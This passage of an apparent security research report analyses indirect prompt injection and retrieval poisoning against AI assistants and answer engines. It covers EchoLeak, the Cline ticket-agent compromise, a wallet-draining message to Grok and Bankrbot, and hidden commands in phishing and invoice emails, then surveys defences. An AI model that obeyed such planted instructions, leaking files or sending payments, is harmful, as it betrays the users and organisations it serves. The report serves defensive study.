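| EchoLeak (demonstration) | Email | Employee's question | Data in an image address |
| ReLeak (demonstration) | Email | Employee's question | Data in an image, file or code request |
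| Bunq (demonstration) | Bank transfer | Customer's question | Phishing message in the answer |
| Cline (harm) | GitHub report | Automatic sorting | Stolen publishing token |

A theft in May 2026 cost more but is a less clear example of retrieval poisoning. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes how someone sent a Morse code message on X that got two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000. The entry's AI-written summary suggests that the thief addressed the agents directly. If so, the text didn't have to be retrieved during someone else's task. The theft does show that a message can trick an agent with a wallet into sending real money.

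### Poisoned emails without known victims

In July 2025, the email-security company Barracuda reported attempts to target AI assistants with malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails (*Threat Spotlight*, 2025). *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a newer campaign that Barracuda described on 7 October 2026. The emails contained a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant. If the employee overlooked the email, the assistant's summary could present it as urgent and prompt them to open it.

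In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contains a hidden instruction to add a false "priority action" to the AI summary, changing a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not report how widespread the October campaign was, and Mascellino's account mentions no company that paid.

Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports that Barracuda counted more than 1 million phishing emails with hidden text. That text was harmless padding meant to get the emails past filters, including AI-powered ones. Unlike the attempts above, it wasn't meant to give orders to an employee's assistant.

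There are signs that more attempts will follow. In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for injecting commands into AI agents. The Zscaler campaigns described earlier had already tried to make agents send payments. Neither report confirms a theft from a company's document store.

### Criminals may have easier routes

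An attacker who has an employee's password doesn't need to send a poisoned email. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a test in which Barracuda staff played criminals who had taken over an email account. They asked Copilot to explain the organisation's structure and current conversations, then had it draft a message to the chief executive in the account owner's style. ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, stresses the main lesson of the same test, that AI gave the attackers no new access but let them use stolen access faster.

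Reports of actual thefts support the same conclusion. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) puts cryptocurrency thefts at more than $600 million by April, and says the methods included deceiving staff and automatically searching for software flaws. In one of these thefts, North Korean-affiliated hackers used employees' credentials and private keys to take about $100,000 from the company Zerion, according to OECD's *North Korean Hackers Use AI-Enhanced Social Engineering to Steal $100K from Zerion* (2026).

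The effort an attack takes probably matters here. A criminal can reuse a phishing kit against thousands of companies for as long as people keep falling for it. An attack like EchoLeak takes expert work to get past several safeguards, and it stops working everywhere once Microsoft fixes its servers. The Cline case fits this explanation because injecting a command was the easy method there. A GitHub account is free, and the agent already had the permissions the attacker wanted.

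### Patches came first, for some products

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and all three ReLeak flaws before the public heard of them. The repairs were on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install and criminals couldn't look for companies that hadn't updated. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that Google reproduces publicly disclosed attacks, generates variants and retrains its defences on the results. Google can also block a new attack quickly by changing a setting, without waiting for a new model.

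This explains why criminals didn't copy those particular attacks after publication, but less about why they didn't use them in the months before. EchoLeak worked from at least January 2025 until that spring, and another team could have found it independently. The underlying weakness also remains. In August 2026, between EchoLeak and ReLeak, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* described another chain of Copilot flaws, which used malicious links and poisoned the assistant's saved memory. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test built on simulated office work, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

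Smaller projects may not have a security team to receive a warning. Khan reported the flaw to Cline and got no response, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. An agent that a company sets up itself, with its own permissions, may also have weaknesses that a patch to Copilot or Gemini won't fix.

### Victims may not be able to tell

EchoLeak would have given the company's administrators no visible sign. The email could tell Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen a normal answer apart from a broken image. Another demonstration, ShadowLeak, used a poisoned email to make ChatGPT's research agent send out data from a Gmail inbox, and it worked every time in controlled tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the agent sent the data from the provider's servers, so the theft might never appear in the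 records of the user's browser or the company's computers.

In such cases, the AI provider may be the only one able to look for victims. Microsoft was fairly well placed to do this for EchoLeak, because the data would have passed through one of its own services. Its finding of no exploitation is therefore more useful than a lack of customer reports, though its value still depends on what Microsoft recorded and how long it kept the records.

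The known cases also suggest that others are missing from the public record. Cline's altered program was on a public download site, and its poisoned ticket was on a public page where an outsider could find it. The Grok theft began with a message on a social network. Stealing a contract leaves no such public trace, and an employee who pays a false invoice may blame an ordinary phishing email.

Poor records aren't evidence that hidden attacks are happening, however. Criminals who steal data for ransom have to tell the victim, and investigators would then try to work out how they got in. If many had used poisoned emails against an AI assistant, at least a few cases would probably be public by now. The best explanation for the lack of known attacks by criminals who want money is therefore that they have easier ways to get in. This reasoning doesn't apply to spies, who have no reason to tell a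 company that they have its documents.

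## How long attackers took to adopt published attacks

Researchers had published most attacks on AI retrieval before anyone reported a company or criminal using them. For four of the five attacks in the table below, the first reported use came between 17 and 28 months after publication. Defenders probably had less warning than that, because an attack can run for months before anyone reports it. The fifth attack is a scam that began years before the research.

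### Five attacks and their dates

Each date is the month of the earliest known public report, and the number in brackets is how many months that was after the demonstration. The table leaves out pranks and researchers' own tests, because nobody stood to gain from them.

| Attack | Public demonstration | First known attempt | First known reach | First known harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden web instructions | February 2023 | August 2024 (18) | None reported | None reported |
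| Deceptive GEO | November 2023 | March 2026 (28) | October 2026 (35) | None reported |
| Fake support numbers | February 2024 | By January 2017 (−85) | July 2025 (17) | August 2025 (18) |
| Memory manipulation | May 2024 | February 2026 (21) | None reported | None reported |
| Poisoned private stores | February 2024 | July 2025 (17) | February 2026 (24) | February 2026 (24) |

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection in February 2023. Eighteen months later, on 13 August 2024, Kaspersky's *Indirect prompt injection* (2024) reported that people were hiding instructions for AI systems in web pages and documents. The ones written for gain were crude self-promotion, and Unit 42 describes the early cases as low-impact. In December 2025, 34 months after the demonstration, Unit 42 reported its first malicious ad-review case, the scam page with hidden commands for an AI reviewer.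 The 18-month figure is more useful to people who screen CVs, and the 34-month figure to people worried about fraud.

The GEO row starts with Aggarwal and colleagues' paper. China Central Television exposed the paid trade in March 2026, and in October NPR reported that ChatGPT was citing fake local newspapers. If the Pravda network was also writing for AI, the dates of the first attempt and first reach move back to February and March 2025, 15 and 16 months after the paper. Aurascape classes the fake airline numbers as GEO too, but they have their own row because the fraud is much older.

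Nobody seems to have demonstrated the fake support number attack before scammers used it, so that row counts the delay from PoisonedRAG (Zou et al.), which showed how a planted statement can control the answer to a chosen question. ZeroFox's July 2025 bulletin is the first dated report of a fake number reaching AI answers. The first case was probably a little earlier, because Notebookcheck also mentions a fake Southwest Airlines number.

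*Man caught in scam* (Willison, 2024) describes an earlier case that doesn't count as retrieval poisoning. A man found a suspicious Facebook support number through Google and asked Meta's chatbot whether it was genuine. The chatbot said it was, but it had made this up rather than retrieved it from a poisoned source. Counting this case would date the first harm 15 months earlier.

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed a mock assistant reloading an attack from its own notes. But the memory row starts in May 2024, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text in a document could plant false memories in ChatGPT, a widely used product. Microsoft reported the "Summarize with AI" buttons in February 2026.

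For private stores, the delay depends heavily on which demonstration we count from. Barracuda reported the first emails with hidden prompts for AI assistants in July 2025. That was 29 months after Greshake and colleagues' paper, 17 months after PoisonedRAG, and one month after Aim Labs published EchoLeak. The harm listed in this row is the Cline attack, which began with a public ticket but entered through a channel that the project's own agent read.

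### Warning time and detection delay

The months in the table combine two different intervals:

reported gap = warning time + detection delay

Warning time is the period from an attack's public demonstration to its first use for gain. Detection delay is the period from that first use to the first public report of it. The reported gap, from demonstration to report, includes both periods, so it is the longest the warning time could have been.

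Even the best-documented harm was recorded with some delay. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1187* dates Alex Rivlin's case to 15 August 2025. But Rivlin called the fake cruise number before a European holiday and was home again when The Washington Post wrote about it, so the fraud happened before that date.

Memory manipulation is the only row where the two parts of the gap can be estimated separately. On 2 July 2025, Yesilyurt wrote that teams were already testing the CiteMET buttons, and Microsoft described the buttons as an attack seven months later. The reported gap of 21 months therefore divides into about 14 months of warning and seven of delay. The warning could be shorter, because someone may have tried the same trick before CiteMET had a name.

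The delay for the scam advertisement can only be given as a range. In August 2024, Securelist reported finding no malicious injections in Kaspersky's collections of scam pages and emails. If those collections were typical, fraudsters began using injections at some point in the following 16 months, which gave defenders between 18 and 34 months of warning. The lower limit is uncertain because Kaspersky searched for well-known phrases and could have missed disguised commands, such as some of those used by the seller in Unit 42's case.

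Delays can be long even when the evidence is public. Khodayari and colleagues published their count in April 2026, but the oldest archive copies they checked, from 18 months earlier, already contained thousands of the instructions.

### Cline, measured in days

The Cline attack has unusually precise dates, and they give very different answers depending on which events one compares. Khan sets out this sequence:

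| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the AI agent that reads tickets |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately |
| 31 January to 3 February | Suspicious failures appear in Cline's release process |
| 9 February | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the agent |
| 17 February | Someone releases the altered version of Cline |

The failures suggest that someone had broken in six to nine days before Khan's post, so the eight days between the post and the altered release may not show how long an attacker took to act on it. If so, the public had no warning before the break-in, although Cline had received a private report 30 days earlier. Khan couldn't tell whether the intruder was a criminal or another researcher, or whether they had come in through the ticket agent.

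The attacker could still act after 9 February because Cline had deleted the wrong publishing token. On 10 February, an anonymous emailer claimed to Khan that stolen credentials still worked. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced them all, and corrected this only after the altered release.

Detection time also varied within this one attack. According to reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, a monitoring company flagged the altered release 14 minutes after it appeared, but the apparent break-in went unreported for at least six days. Khan noticed it only because he had been checking Cline's records since finding the flaw.

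### Harms that nobody has reported

An empty cell in the table means that nobody had reported harm from the attack by December 2026. The gap between demonstration and reported harm is therefore at least 46 months for hidden web instructions, 37 for deceptive GEO, and 31 for memory manipulation. Attackers may already be using these methods unnoticed, in which case defenders have no warning time left.

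Leaving out the cases where no harm has yet come to light would make attackers look too fast. The two completed harm cases took 18 and 24 months, an average of 21. If the other three harms had all come to light in December 2026, the average for the five would be 31 months. The true average must be at least that, and it has no upper limit, because some of these harms may never happen. Five cases are too few for a useful average, but leaving out unfinished cases would also skew the average of a longer list.

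### Abuse that came before the research

In January 2017, NPR's *Searching For 'Facebook Customer Service' Can Lead To A Scam* reported that Google was showing a scam phone number in a highlighted box above its ordinary results. Facebook had no support line for ordinary users. A researcher who called the number reached a man who claimed to work for Facebook and told him to buy an iTunes gift card and read out its code. The number had been circulating on Facebook's own pages for at least a year.

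Scammers had a good reason to aim for the top answer even before language models wrote it. Google's box worked much like an AI answer, because software chose one page's claim and presented it as the answer. People in the US searched for the phrase about 27,000 times a month. If every search showed the scammers' number and 2% led to a call (the invented rate from the airline example), the scammers would have received 540 calls a month. The airline example produced only 20, because the planted number appeared in just 1% of answers.

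Similarly, Securelist mentions anecdotal evidence that job applicants used to add the name of a prestigious university to their CVs in invisible text to get past older screening software. Replacing the university's name with a command to a language model is an obvious next step.

Whether defenders had any warning depends on how broadly one defines the attack. Fake numbers appeared in automated answers at least seven years before PoisonedRAG, so on the broad definition the research gave no warning. If the attack must involve a language model, the first dated case came 17 months after the paper. The broad definition is more useful to a search company, because it already knew about the scam and had some years of data on how it spread.

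### Software flaws: exploited within days

Attackers adopt newly published software flaws much faster than they have adopted attacks on AI retrieval. *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), by the Google-owned security company Mandiant, put the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack at five days for flaws exploited in 2023, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* reports that about 29% of the flaws first known to have been exploited in 2025 came under attack on or before the day they entered the public catalogue, which gave defenders no advance public warning.

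A software fix can help attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the program's old and new versions. Code written to attack one unpatched machine will often work on thousands of others. Planted text, by contrast, has to compete with other pages for each question, and may not work every time.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because Mandiant and VulnCheck measure how quickly attackers exploit individual flaws, whereas "indirect prompt injection" is a family of attacks. Cline's flaw is a closer match, and the altered release came eight days after the flaw was published, in line with Mandiant's figures. EchoLeak is also an individual flaw, but Microsoft had fixed it before Aim Labs published it.

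### Search spam: no wait for researchers

Search spam didn't start with a research paper. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), which introduced Google, Sergey Brin and Larry Page wrote that numerous companies already specialised in manipulating search engines for profit, and that people abused any text on a page that visitors couldn't see. Hiding text for machines to read was therefore a familiar trick 25 years before Greshake and colleagues' paper.

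Spammers could work this way without understanding the ranking system because they got quick feedback. They could change a page, wait for the search engine to visit it, and see whether it ranked higher. GEO vendors can do much the same by asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly, though the answers vary more than search rankings do.

### Altered images: published in 2013, seldom used

Image recognition is the opposite case. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that changes too small for people to notice could make a model misidentify a picture. Researchers have since published a very large number of such attacks. These attacks typically use gradients, which are calculations of how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer.

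Criminals have mostly ignored this work. In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues reviewed real attacks on systems that use machine learning and found that attackers relied on simple tactics. For instance, phishers cropped or blurred company logos to get past software that recognises them, which takes almost no effort and no knowledge of the model.

Attackers may never adopt an elaborate method of poisoning retrieval if a simpler one works. Zou and colleagues' attack hardly needed its automatic search for better wording, so someone who plants text for money would presumably just copy the target question into it. Defenders who watched only for optimised wording would be preparing for the less likely attack.

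### Why some attacks spread quickly

These cases suggest four explanations for how quickly attackers adopt an attack: how much it costs, how much it earns, how many targets are in use, and whether an existing business can add it to its services. The table below covers two of them. Its cases are narrower than those in the first table, where skill and cost vary widely within a row.

| Attack | New skill needed | Existing business it fits | First known attempt |
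| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake support numbers | None | Support-line fraud | Older than the research |
| Hidden praise in CVs | None | None, but an old applicants' trick | 18 months |
| "Remember us" buttons | Installing a free plugin | Search marketing | 21 months |
| False ratings for AI answers | Little, with bought software | Search marketing | 28 months |
| Commands to an AI ad reviewer | Some web coding | Scam advertising | 34 months |
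| Emails that make an assistant leak files | Expert work | No obvious one | None reported, 18 months after EchoLeak |
| Subtly altered images | Expert work | No obvious one | Seldom used after 13 years |

Attackers generally took longer to adopt attacks that need more skill. The pattern is suggestive, but with so few cases it would be easy to pick examples that fit.

**Effort.** The memory buttons are the clearest evidence that the effort an attack requires affects how soon it is adopted. There was no known commercial use for 13 months after Rehberger's demonstration. Once CiteMET offered a simple method, teams were testing it within days, according to Yesilyurt. Yesilyurt was promoting the method and had reason to exaggerate the response, but Microsoft later found requests from 31 companies. A marketer could have had the same idea earlier, so the delay may have had as much to do with the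 lack of a ready-made method as with the difficulty of the attack.

Google's main explanation for the slow start is that attackers considered indirect prompt injection exotic and difficult, and that compromised AI systems often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. This fits the lack of thefts, but attackers don't always need proof of a payoff. The 31 companies adopted memory buttons, which are nearly free, in the hope of gaining customers, without any public evidence that the buttons increased sales.

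**Targets in use.** An attack is of little use until there are systems to use it on. This helps explain why CVs came first. Securelist cites a poll in which half of recruiters said AI relieved them of mundane tasks. The Cline case is stronger evidence. Hidden instructions had been publicly known for almost three years, but the first suspicious failures came 41 days after Cline switched on its ticket agent. Khan notes that another security company had already described the same kind of mistake, and that a tool for the later stages of the attack was publicly available. So the attacker may have waited much longer for a suitable target than for a technique.

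The fastest adoption in these cases came from an existing business, search spam, which appeared in Google's new AI summaries in March 2024. The spammers probably didn't need to target AI deliberately.

A newer example adds prompt injection to invoice fraud. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails that the company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails, mostly addressed to financial controllers, contained fake invoices for around $88,000, forged reply chains and a discount that was about to expire. They also contained a hidden instruction for any AI agent that read them. The senders lost nothing by adding it, because the invoice could still fool a human reader if the agent ignored the instruction.

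Attackers' existing businesses explain more of the fast cases than cost alone does, because a fake support line is expensive to run from scratch. But the first known attempt on an AI reviewer came 34 months after the demonstration, even though scam advertisers had been in business for decades. The delay may be because few advertising systems used AI reviewers in 2023, but advertising companies don't publish enough about their systems for anyone to check.

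### Whether AI agents shorten the gap

AI agents could speed up the adoption of published attacks. Agents are better targets because they can make payments or run code for an attacker, and attackers can also use agents to do their own work more cheaply. Google expected both in April 2026, when it predicted that attempts would soon grow in number and sophistication.

The fake licence-key page that Mascellino describes shows that by July 2026 criminals were targeting agents that can make payments, although none of these criminals is known to have received any money.

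Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives the best recent account of attackers' costs. On 24 November it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. Its account covers cyberattacks in general, so it doesn't show that retrieval poisoning has increased.

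Known attacks could come with less warning if they become faster to carry out. In the airline example, planted text brings in $600 a month. If writing and posting it costs $1,000 a month in someone's time, nobody will bother. If an agent does the work for $100, the attack makes $500. Defenders who wait for a new paper would get no signal, because the relevant paper came out years earlier.

Many published attacks may not yet be worth the effort. If costs fall quickly, several could become profitable at about the same time. Ready-made criminal tools, like the ones Underhill reported, could speed this up. They may not spread as fast as CiteMET, a marketing plugin that is legal to advertise and easy to find, because their sellers have to be more discreet.

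The first table doesn't yet show gaps getting shorter. Leaving out fake numbers, the first attempts came 18, 28, 17 and 21 months after the demonstrations, in date order. Even a falling trend would be hard to trust, because recent attacks have had less time to show a long gap. An attack demonstrated in June 2025 can't have a reported gap of more than 18 months by December 2026. If criminals adopt half of such attacks within a year and the rest after three years, only the fast half would appear in the data so far. A fair test would take all the attacks published in each year, including those nobody adopted, and compare the share adopted within, say, 12 months of publication.

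## What defenders can do with the warning they get

A warning is useful only if the defender can finish a defence before attackers start. A defence against a published attack is ready in time if:

time to notice the demonstration + time to build and deploy < warning time

Suppose an operator takes three months to notice a new paper and decide to act, then two months to build and deploy a filter or 18 months to redesign the retrieval system. With these invented figures, the filter would be ready five months after publication and the redesign 21 months after.

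| Warning time | Filter | Redesign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 months late | 21 months late |
| 14 months | 9 months early | 7 months late |
| 24 months | 19 months early | 3 months early |

The middle row uses the estimated warning time for the "Summarize with AI" buttons. Even an operator who noticed the demonstration on the day it appeared would have finished the redesign four months late. With no warning, only defences already in place can help. Having no warning is becoming more common for software flaws. The share that attackers had already used by the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to about 29% in 2025, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026*.

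Some systems need an even earlier start. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, points out that organisations must replace vulnerable encryption before large quantum computers exist, and sooner still if their data has to stay secret for a long time. A company's document store has a similar problem, because text planted before a filter is installed is still there afterwards. The time allowed for building the filter should therefore include time to check old documents.

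### Starting early or waiting for an incident

Preparing for every published attack would waste a lot of money. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* identified 495 software flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Nobody has a comparable rate for retrieval poisoning. The previous section compared dates for five attacks, and people have attempted all of them. But those are broad, well-known types, so they don't show how often people attempt the attacks described in new papers.

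In an invented example of this decision, the filter costs $200,000 and the redesign $3 million. If the attack comes, it starts 14 months after the demonstration, goes unreported for seven months, and costs the operator $50,000 a month until the defence works.

An operator who waits for the first public report starts work in month 21 and has the filter ready in month 23, after nine months of losses. Waiting therefore costs $650,000 if the attack comes ($200,000 for the filter plus $450,000 in losses) and nothing if it doesn't. Starting at the demonstration costs $200,000 either way, so it is cheaper on average if the chance of attack is above 31% (200,000/650,000). The same calculation for the redesign has to include the seven months of losses that would occur even with an early start.

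| Defence | Monthly loss under attack | Start early if the chance of attack is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter | $50,000 | 31% |
| Filter | $500,000 | 4% |
| Redesign | $50,000 | 77% |
| Redesign | $500,000 | 25% |

The table leaves out the risk that a defence built early will be out of date by the time anyone attacks, which is a reason to wait. It also counts only the operator's losses. When an answer engine gives out a scammer's phone number, most of the loss falls on the caller, so an operator that considers only its own losses will start too late.

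*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) makes a theoretical case for waiting to see which attacks happen before defending against them. It models a defender who spreads a fixed budget over the routes an attacker might take, where spending on a route makes it more expensive to use. The reactive defender starts out knowing none of the routes and, after each attack, shifts some money towards the ones the attacker used, so they spend nothing on attacks that never happen. Over enough rounds, the attacker's return on spending is at most slightly higher than against the best fixed plan, even if the planner had known every route in advance.

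This result depends mainly on two conditions: no single attack is catastrophic, and the defender can move the budget around freely. Barth and colleagues also assume that the defender sees each attack. For filters, an answer engine roughly meets the first two conditions, because it can survive some wrong answers and its engineers can be reassigned. But it often doesn't see the attacks, since a cheated traveller calls the bank and not the search company. An organisation whose assistant can send out confidential files may be too badly damaged by the first attack to learn from it, so it has a stronger reason to prepare. An 18-month redesign also ties up any defender's budget.

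An operator can split the expensive redesign into two stages, planning and testing it when the demonstration appears, then paying for the full version once someone finds real attempts. This works only if someone is looking for attempts, which is why the early-warning measures below are worth funding.

### Answer engines: limiting what one page can do

PoisonedRAG showed that a model can repeat a false answer when only one of its five texts is planted. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, reduce this risk by having the model read the texts separately before it combines them:

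1. The search system returns a ranked list of texts, usually ten in their tests.
2. The model answers the question from each text alone.
3. A smaller program compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other.
4. The software picks the largest group of texts whose answers don't conflict. If two groups are equally large, it takes the one with higher-ranked texts.
5. The model writes the final answer from that group.

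If eight pages give an airline's real phone number and two give a scammer's, the eight form the largest group, and the defense removes the other two before the model writes the answer. The same procedure works against injected commands, because a page that makes the model recommend the attacker's product will usually produce an answer that conflicts with those from the other pages.

The table shows accuracy for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, a question set that PoisonedRAG also used. One of the ten texts contained an injected command.

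| System | No attack | Command in top-ranked text | Command in lowest-ranked text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

False statements without commands gave similar trends. The defence reduces accuracy almost not at all, but it needs an extra model call for each text. With Mistral 7B, a small open model, the median time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. A version for 50 texts, which samples small groups of them and picks high-ranked texts more often, took 1.32 seconds instead of 0.25.

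Shen and colleagues also prove that if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the fetched texts and the contradiction checker makes few enough mistakes, the chance that any malicious text survives shrinks exponentially as the number of texts grows. For ten texts, two of them malicious, the checker must wrongly see a contradiction between two honest answers less than about 6% of the time, and the limit gets stricter with more texts. The checker they used got about 9% of ordinary test pairs wrong and 30% of deliberately difficult ones. Those tests also count other kinds of mistake, so the comparison is rough, but the real system may not meet the theorem's conditions.

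The experiments are more reassuring. Inverting 30% of the checker's verdicts at random hardly changed accuracy. The team also tried to fool the checker with planted text that gives the answer as "A or B", where A is correct and B is false. When placed in the top-ranked of 50 texts, this attack got into the final group for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose A.

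The assumption that most pages are honest is a bigger problem in practice. When one invented page is nearly the only source on a topic, there is no honest majority. Fake support phone numbers can be worse, because scammers copy the same number to many sites, including some high-ranking university sites. The method also suits factual questions better than recommendations. Honest reviewers disagree about cameras, for example, and the software then favours the view with the most or the highest-ranked pages.

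Two newer defences treat agreement between pages in opposite ways. *ShieldRAG* (2026) looks for more agreement by searching again for each candidate answer, with a question rewritten around that answer and the documents that suggested it excluded. The new evidence may also be poisoned. *GuardRAG* (2026) treats some agreement as suspicious and removes clusters of documents that look coordinated. It works less well when the system fetches only a few poisoned documents, and it may remove honest documents that happen to agree. An operator can't tell which approach is right for a given question by counting matching pages, because ten copies of a scam look much like ten copies of a genuine press release. The operator would also need to know whether the pages came from independent publishers.

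Few defences protect questions that nobody has tested. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers 56 works that are mainly about defence, and credits only two with overall protection for unknown future questions or for records that an attacker explores step by step.

### Answer engines: demoting pages written to be cited

A contradiction check can't catch a page that states the same facts as competing pages but in a form that models are more likely to cite. Li and colleagues built GEO Defender for this case in 2026. Neither of its two parts requires retraining the model that writes the answers.

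The first part changes the ranking. Each training example contains an ordinary web page, a version of it rewritten by a GEO method, and another relevant page. The researchers trained a small ranking model to put both ordinary pages above the rewritten one, while keeping the ordinary pages in roughly their original order. The second part is a set of written guidelines for the answering model. Another model compares cases where the defence worked with cases where it failed, and notes signs that a page is manipulated or harmless.

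The test had 616 cases, each with nine ordinary pages and one rewritten page. It covered seven GEO methods and five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. An attack counted as successful if the answer used the rewritten page as a source.

| Defence | Attack success | Use of ordinary pages, compared with an answer where no page was rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.32% | 87.80% |
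| Filter for unusual text | 50.03% | 87.74% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 46.98% | 83.31% |
| GEO Defender | 6.20% | 94.12% |

The filter failed because the rewritten pages read normally. Fact checking would fail too, since the rewriting preserves the facts. The fixed warning made GPT-5.5 less likely to use any source, and its use of ordinary pages fell from 89.66% to 71.67%. GEO Defender needed only 36 training examples from three GEO methods, and it also worked on the other four methods.

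The fall from 50% to 6% is not clearly good news, because the defence does much more than remove an unfair advantage. The system chose five of ten pages for each answer, so an average page would reach the model half the time without any rewriting. At 6%, the defence excludes nearly all rewritten pages. One of the seven methods is the original GEO technique of adding quotations and statistics, which an honest business might use. Li and colleagues accept that honest and malicious optimisation use the same mechanism and differ only in intent, which a ranking model can't detect. An operator that deploys such a defence is in effect penalising the style, and should probably tell website owners.

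### Answer engines: verified directories

Unlike with most answers, the company concerned can state the correct phone number or login address. An answer engine could keep a directory of contact details that it has checked with each company, and copy its answer from there whenever someone asks for a support line or login page. Planted pages would then have no influence on the answer, however well they ranked.

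The list could be useful with only a few hundred entries. Dark Sourcery found attacks on customers of 374 well-known brands, and a small team could maintain that many. Some entries would need to record that a company has no support number. Facebook had no support line for ordinary users when scammers put a fake one in Google's answer box, so a directory that held only phone numbers would not have covered this case. The list would also need to record which brands have closed, because criminals have copied the websites of shops that no longer exist.

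The directory is least reliable for small companies. Checking who controls thousands of them is expensive, and a criminal who registers before the real company does could get a fraudulent number listed as genuine. If a company has no entry, the engine could link to its official site without repeating a number from elsewhere. That would annoy some users, and the engine would still have to identify the official site correctly.

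### Organisations that search their own documents

Unlike an answer engine that searches the web, an organisation can control what enters its document store. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defences against poisoning by a single document, all designed for a document already in the store. It may be simpler to keep emails, tickets and CVs in a separate collection from approved policies and contracts. An assistant could then read a supplier's email to summarise it, but take bank details only from the supplier's approved record. A company's documents have no equivalent of Google's ranking, so a system like ReliabilityRAG can use the collection each document belongs to instead of search rank.

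The organisation can also choose the format in which the model receives a page. Keeping the page's structure shows when a command comes from a hidden element, which reduced compliance with such commands in tests by Khodayari and colleagues. A structured outline of the page as a browser displays it worked as well as full HTML and caused errors in 3.5% of trials, far fewer than HTML did, so it is probably the better choice.

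Removing hidden text before the model reads a page adds a slight delay. In Guo and Wei's tests, removing it and cleaning up unusual characters also reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. These steps don't remove visible commands, but requiring a citation for every sentence cut the success of those commands by 78%.

Any filter will miss some attacks, and how much that matters depends on whether the attacker needs one success or thousands. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" when a single success can leak private data. If an attacker sends 100 different emails and each has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 63%. The same filter would be very valuable to an answer engine. If it blocked 99% of planted support numbers, the scammer's takings in the airline example would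 fall from $600 a month to $6, and the scam would stop paying.

When one successful attack is enough to do harm, it is safer to limit what the assistant can do after it reads untrusted text. Gavish lists three controls that Google uses in its office software. The assistant asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, the software cleans web addresses, and rules restrict which tools the assistant may use one after another. In an attack like EchoLeak, cleaning the image's address could remove the stolen data before it leaves the company. A rule about tools could stop an assistant that has just opened an outsider's email from sending a message to a new address.

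These controls don't depend on recognising the malicious text. Google can change them by updating a setting, so their build time in the timing rule may be days. Gavish gives no figures for how many attacks the controls stop. Their main drawback is inconvenience, and users who see too many confirmation requests may start approving them without reading. The controls don't help when an employee believes a false invoice, so a company still needs its ordinary payment check, such as calling the supplier on a number it already has.

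| Defence | Injected commands | Planted claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing hidden text, or showing the page's structure | Reduces them | No effect on visible claims |
| Limiting the assistant's actions | Limits the damage | No effect if a person acts on the claim |
| Comparing answers from separate texts | Works if most texts are honest | Works if most texts are honest |
| Demoting pages rewritten by GEO | Not designed for this | Only if the page uses GEO techniques |
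| Verified directory | Protects the details it lists | Protects the details it lists |
| Separating outsiders' documents from approved ones | Reduces exposure | Reduces exposure |

### Companies whose names scammers use

An impersonated company can't change an answer engine's ranking or the model behind it. Dark Sourcery reports that most of the companies its researchers contacted said the problem wasn't theirs. But some useful steps are cheap and take only days, so they are usually possible even with little warning.

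A company can give the engine a genuine source to fetch by publishing a page with its contact details in plain text, including a statement that it has no phone support if that is true. However, Ahrefs' test with an invented brand showed that models don't automatically treat an official denial as true. A company that closes a brand can keep the old web address for a few dollars a year and post a notice there, so that people who still ask about the brand can find accurate information.

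A company also needs to check what AI search engines tell its customers. If a scam phone number appears in one answer in 50, the company has to ask about 150 questions for a 95% chance of seeing it, which takes three weeks at 50 questions a week. The questions should use customers' own wording and cover urgent problems, such as a cancelled flight or locked account, because scammers concentrate on those.

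### Seeing attacks sooner

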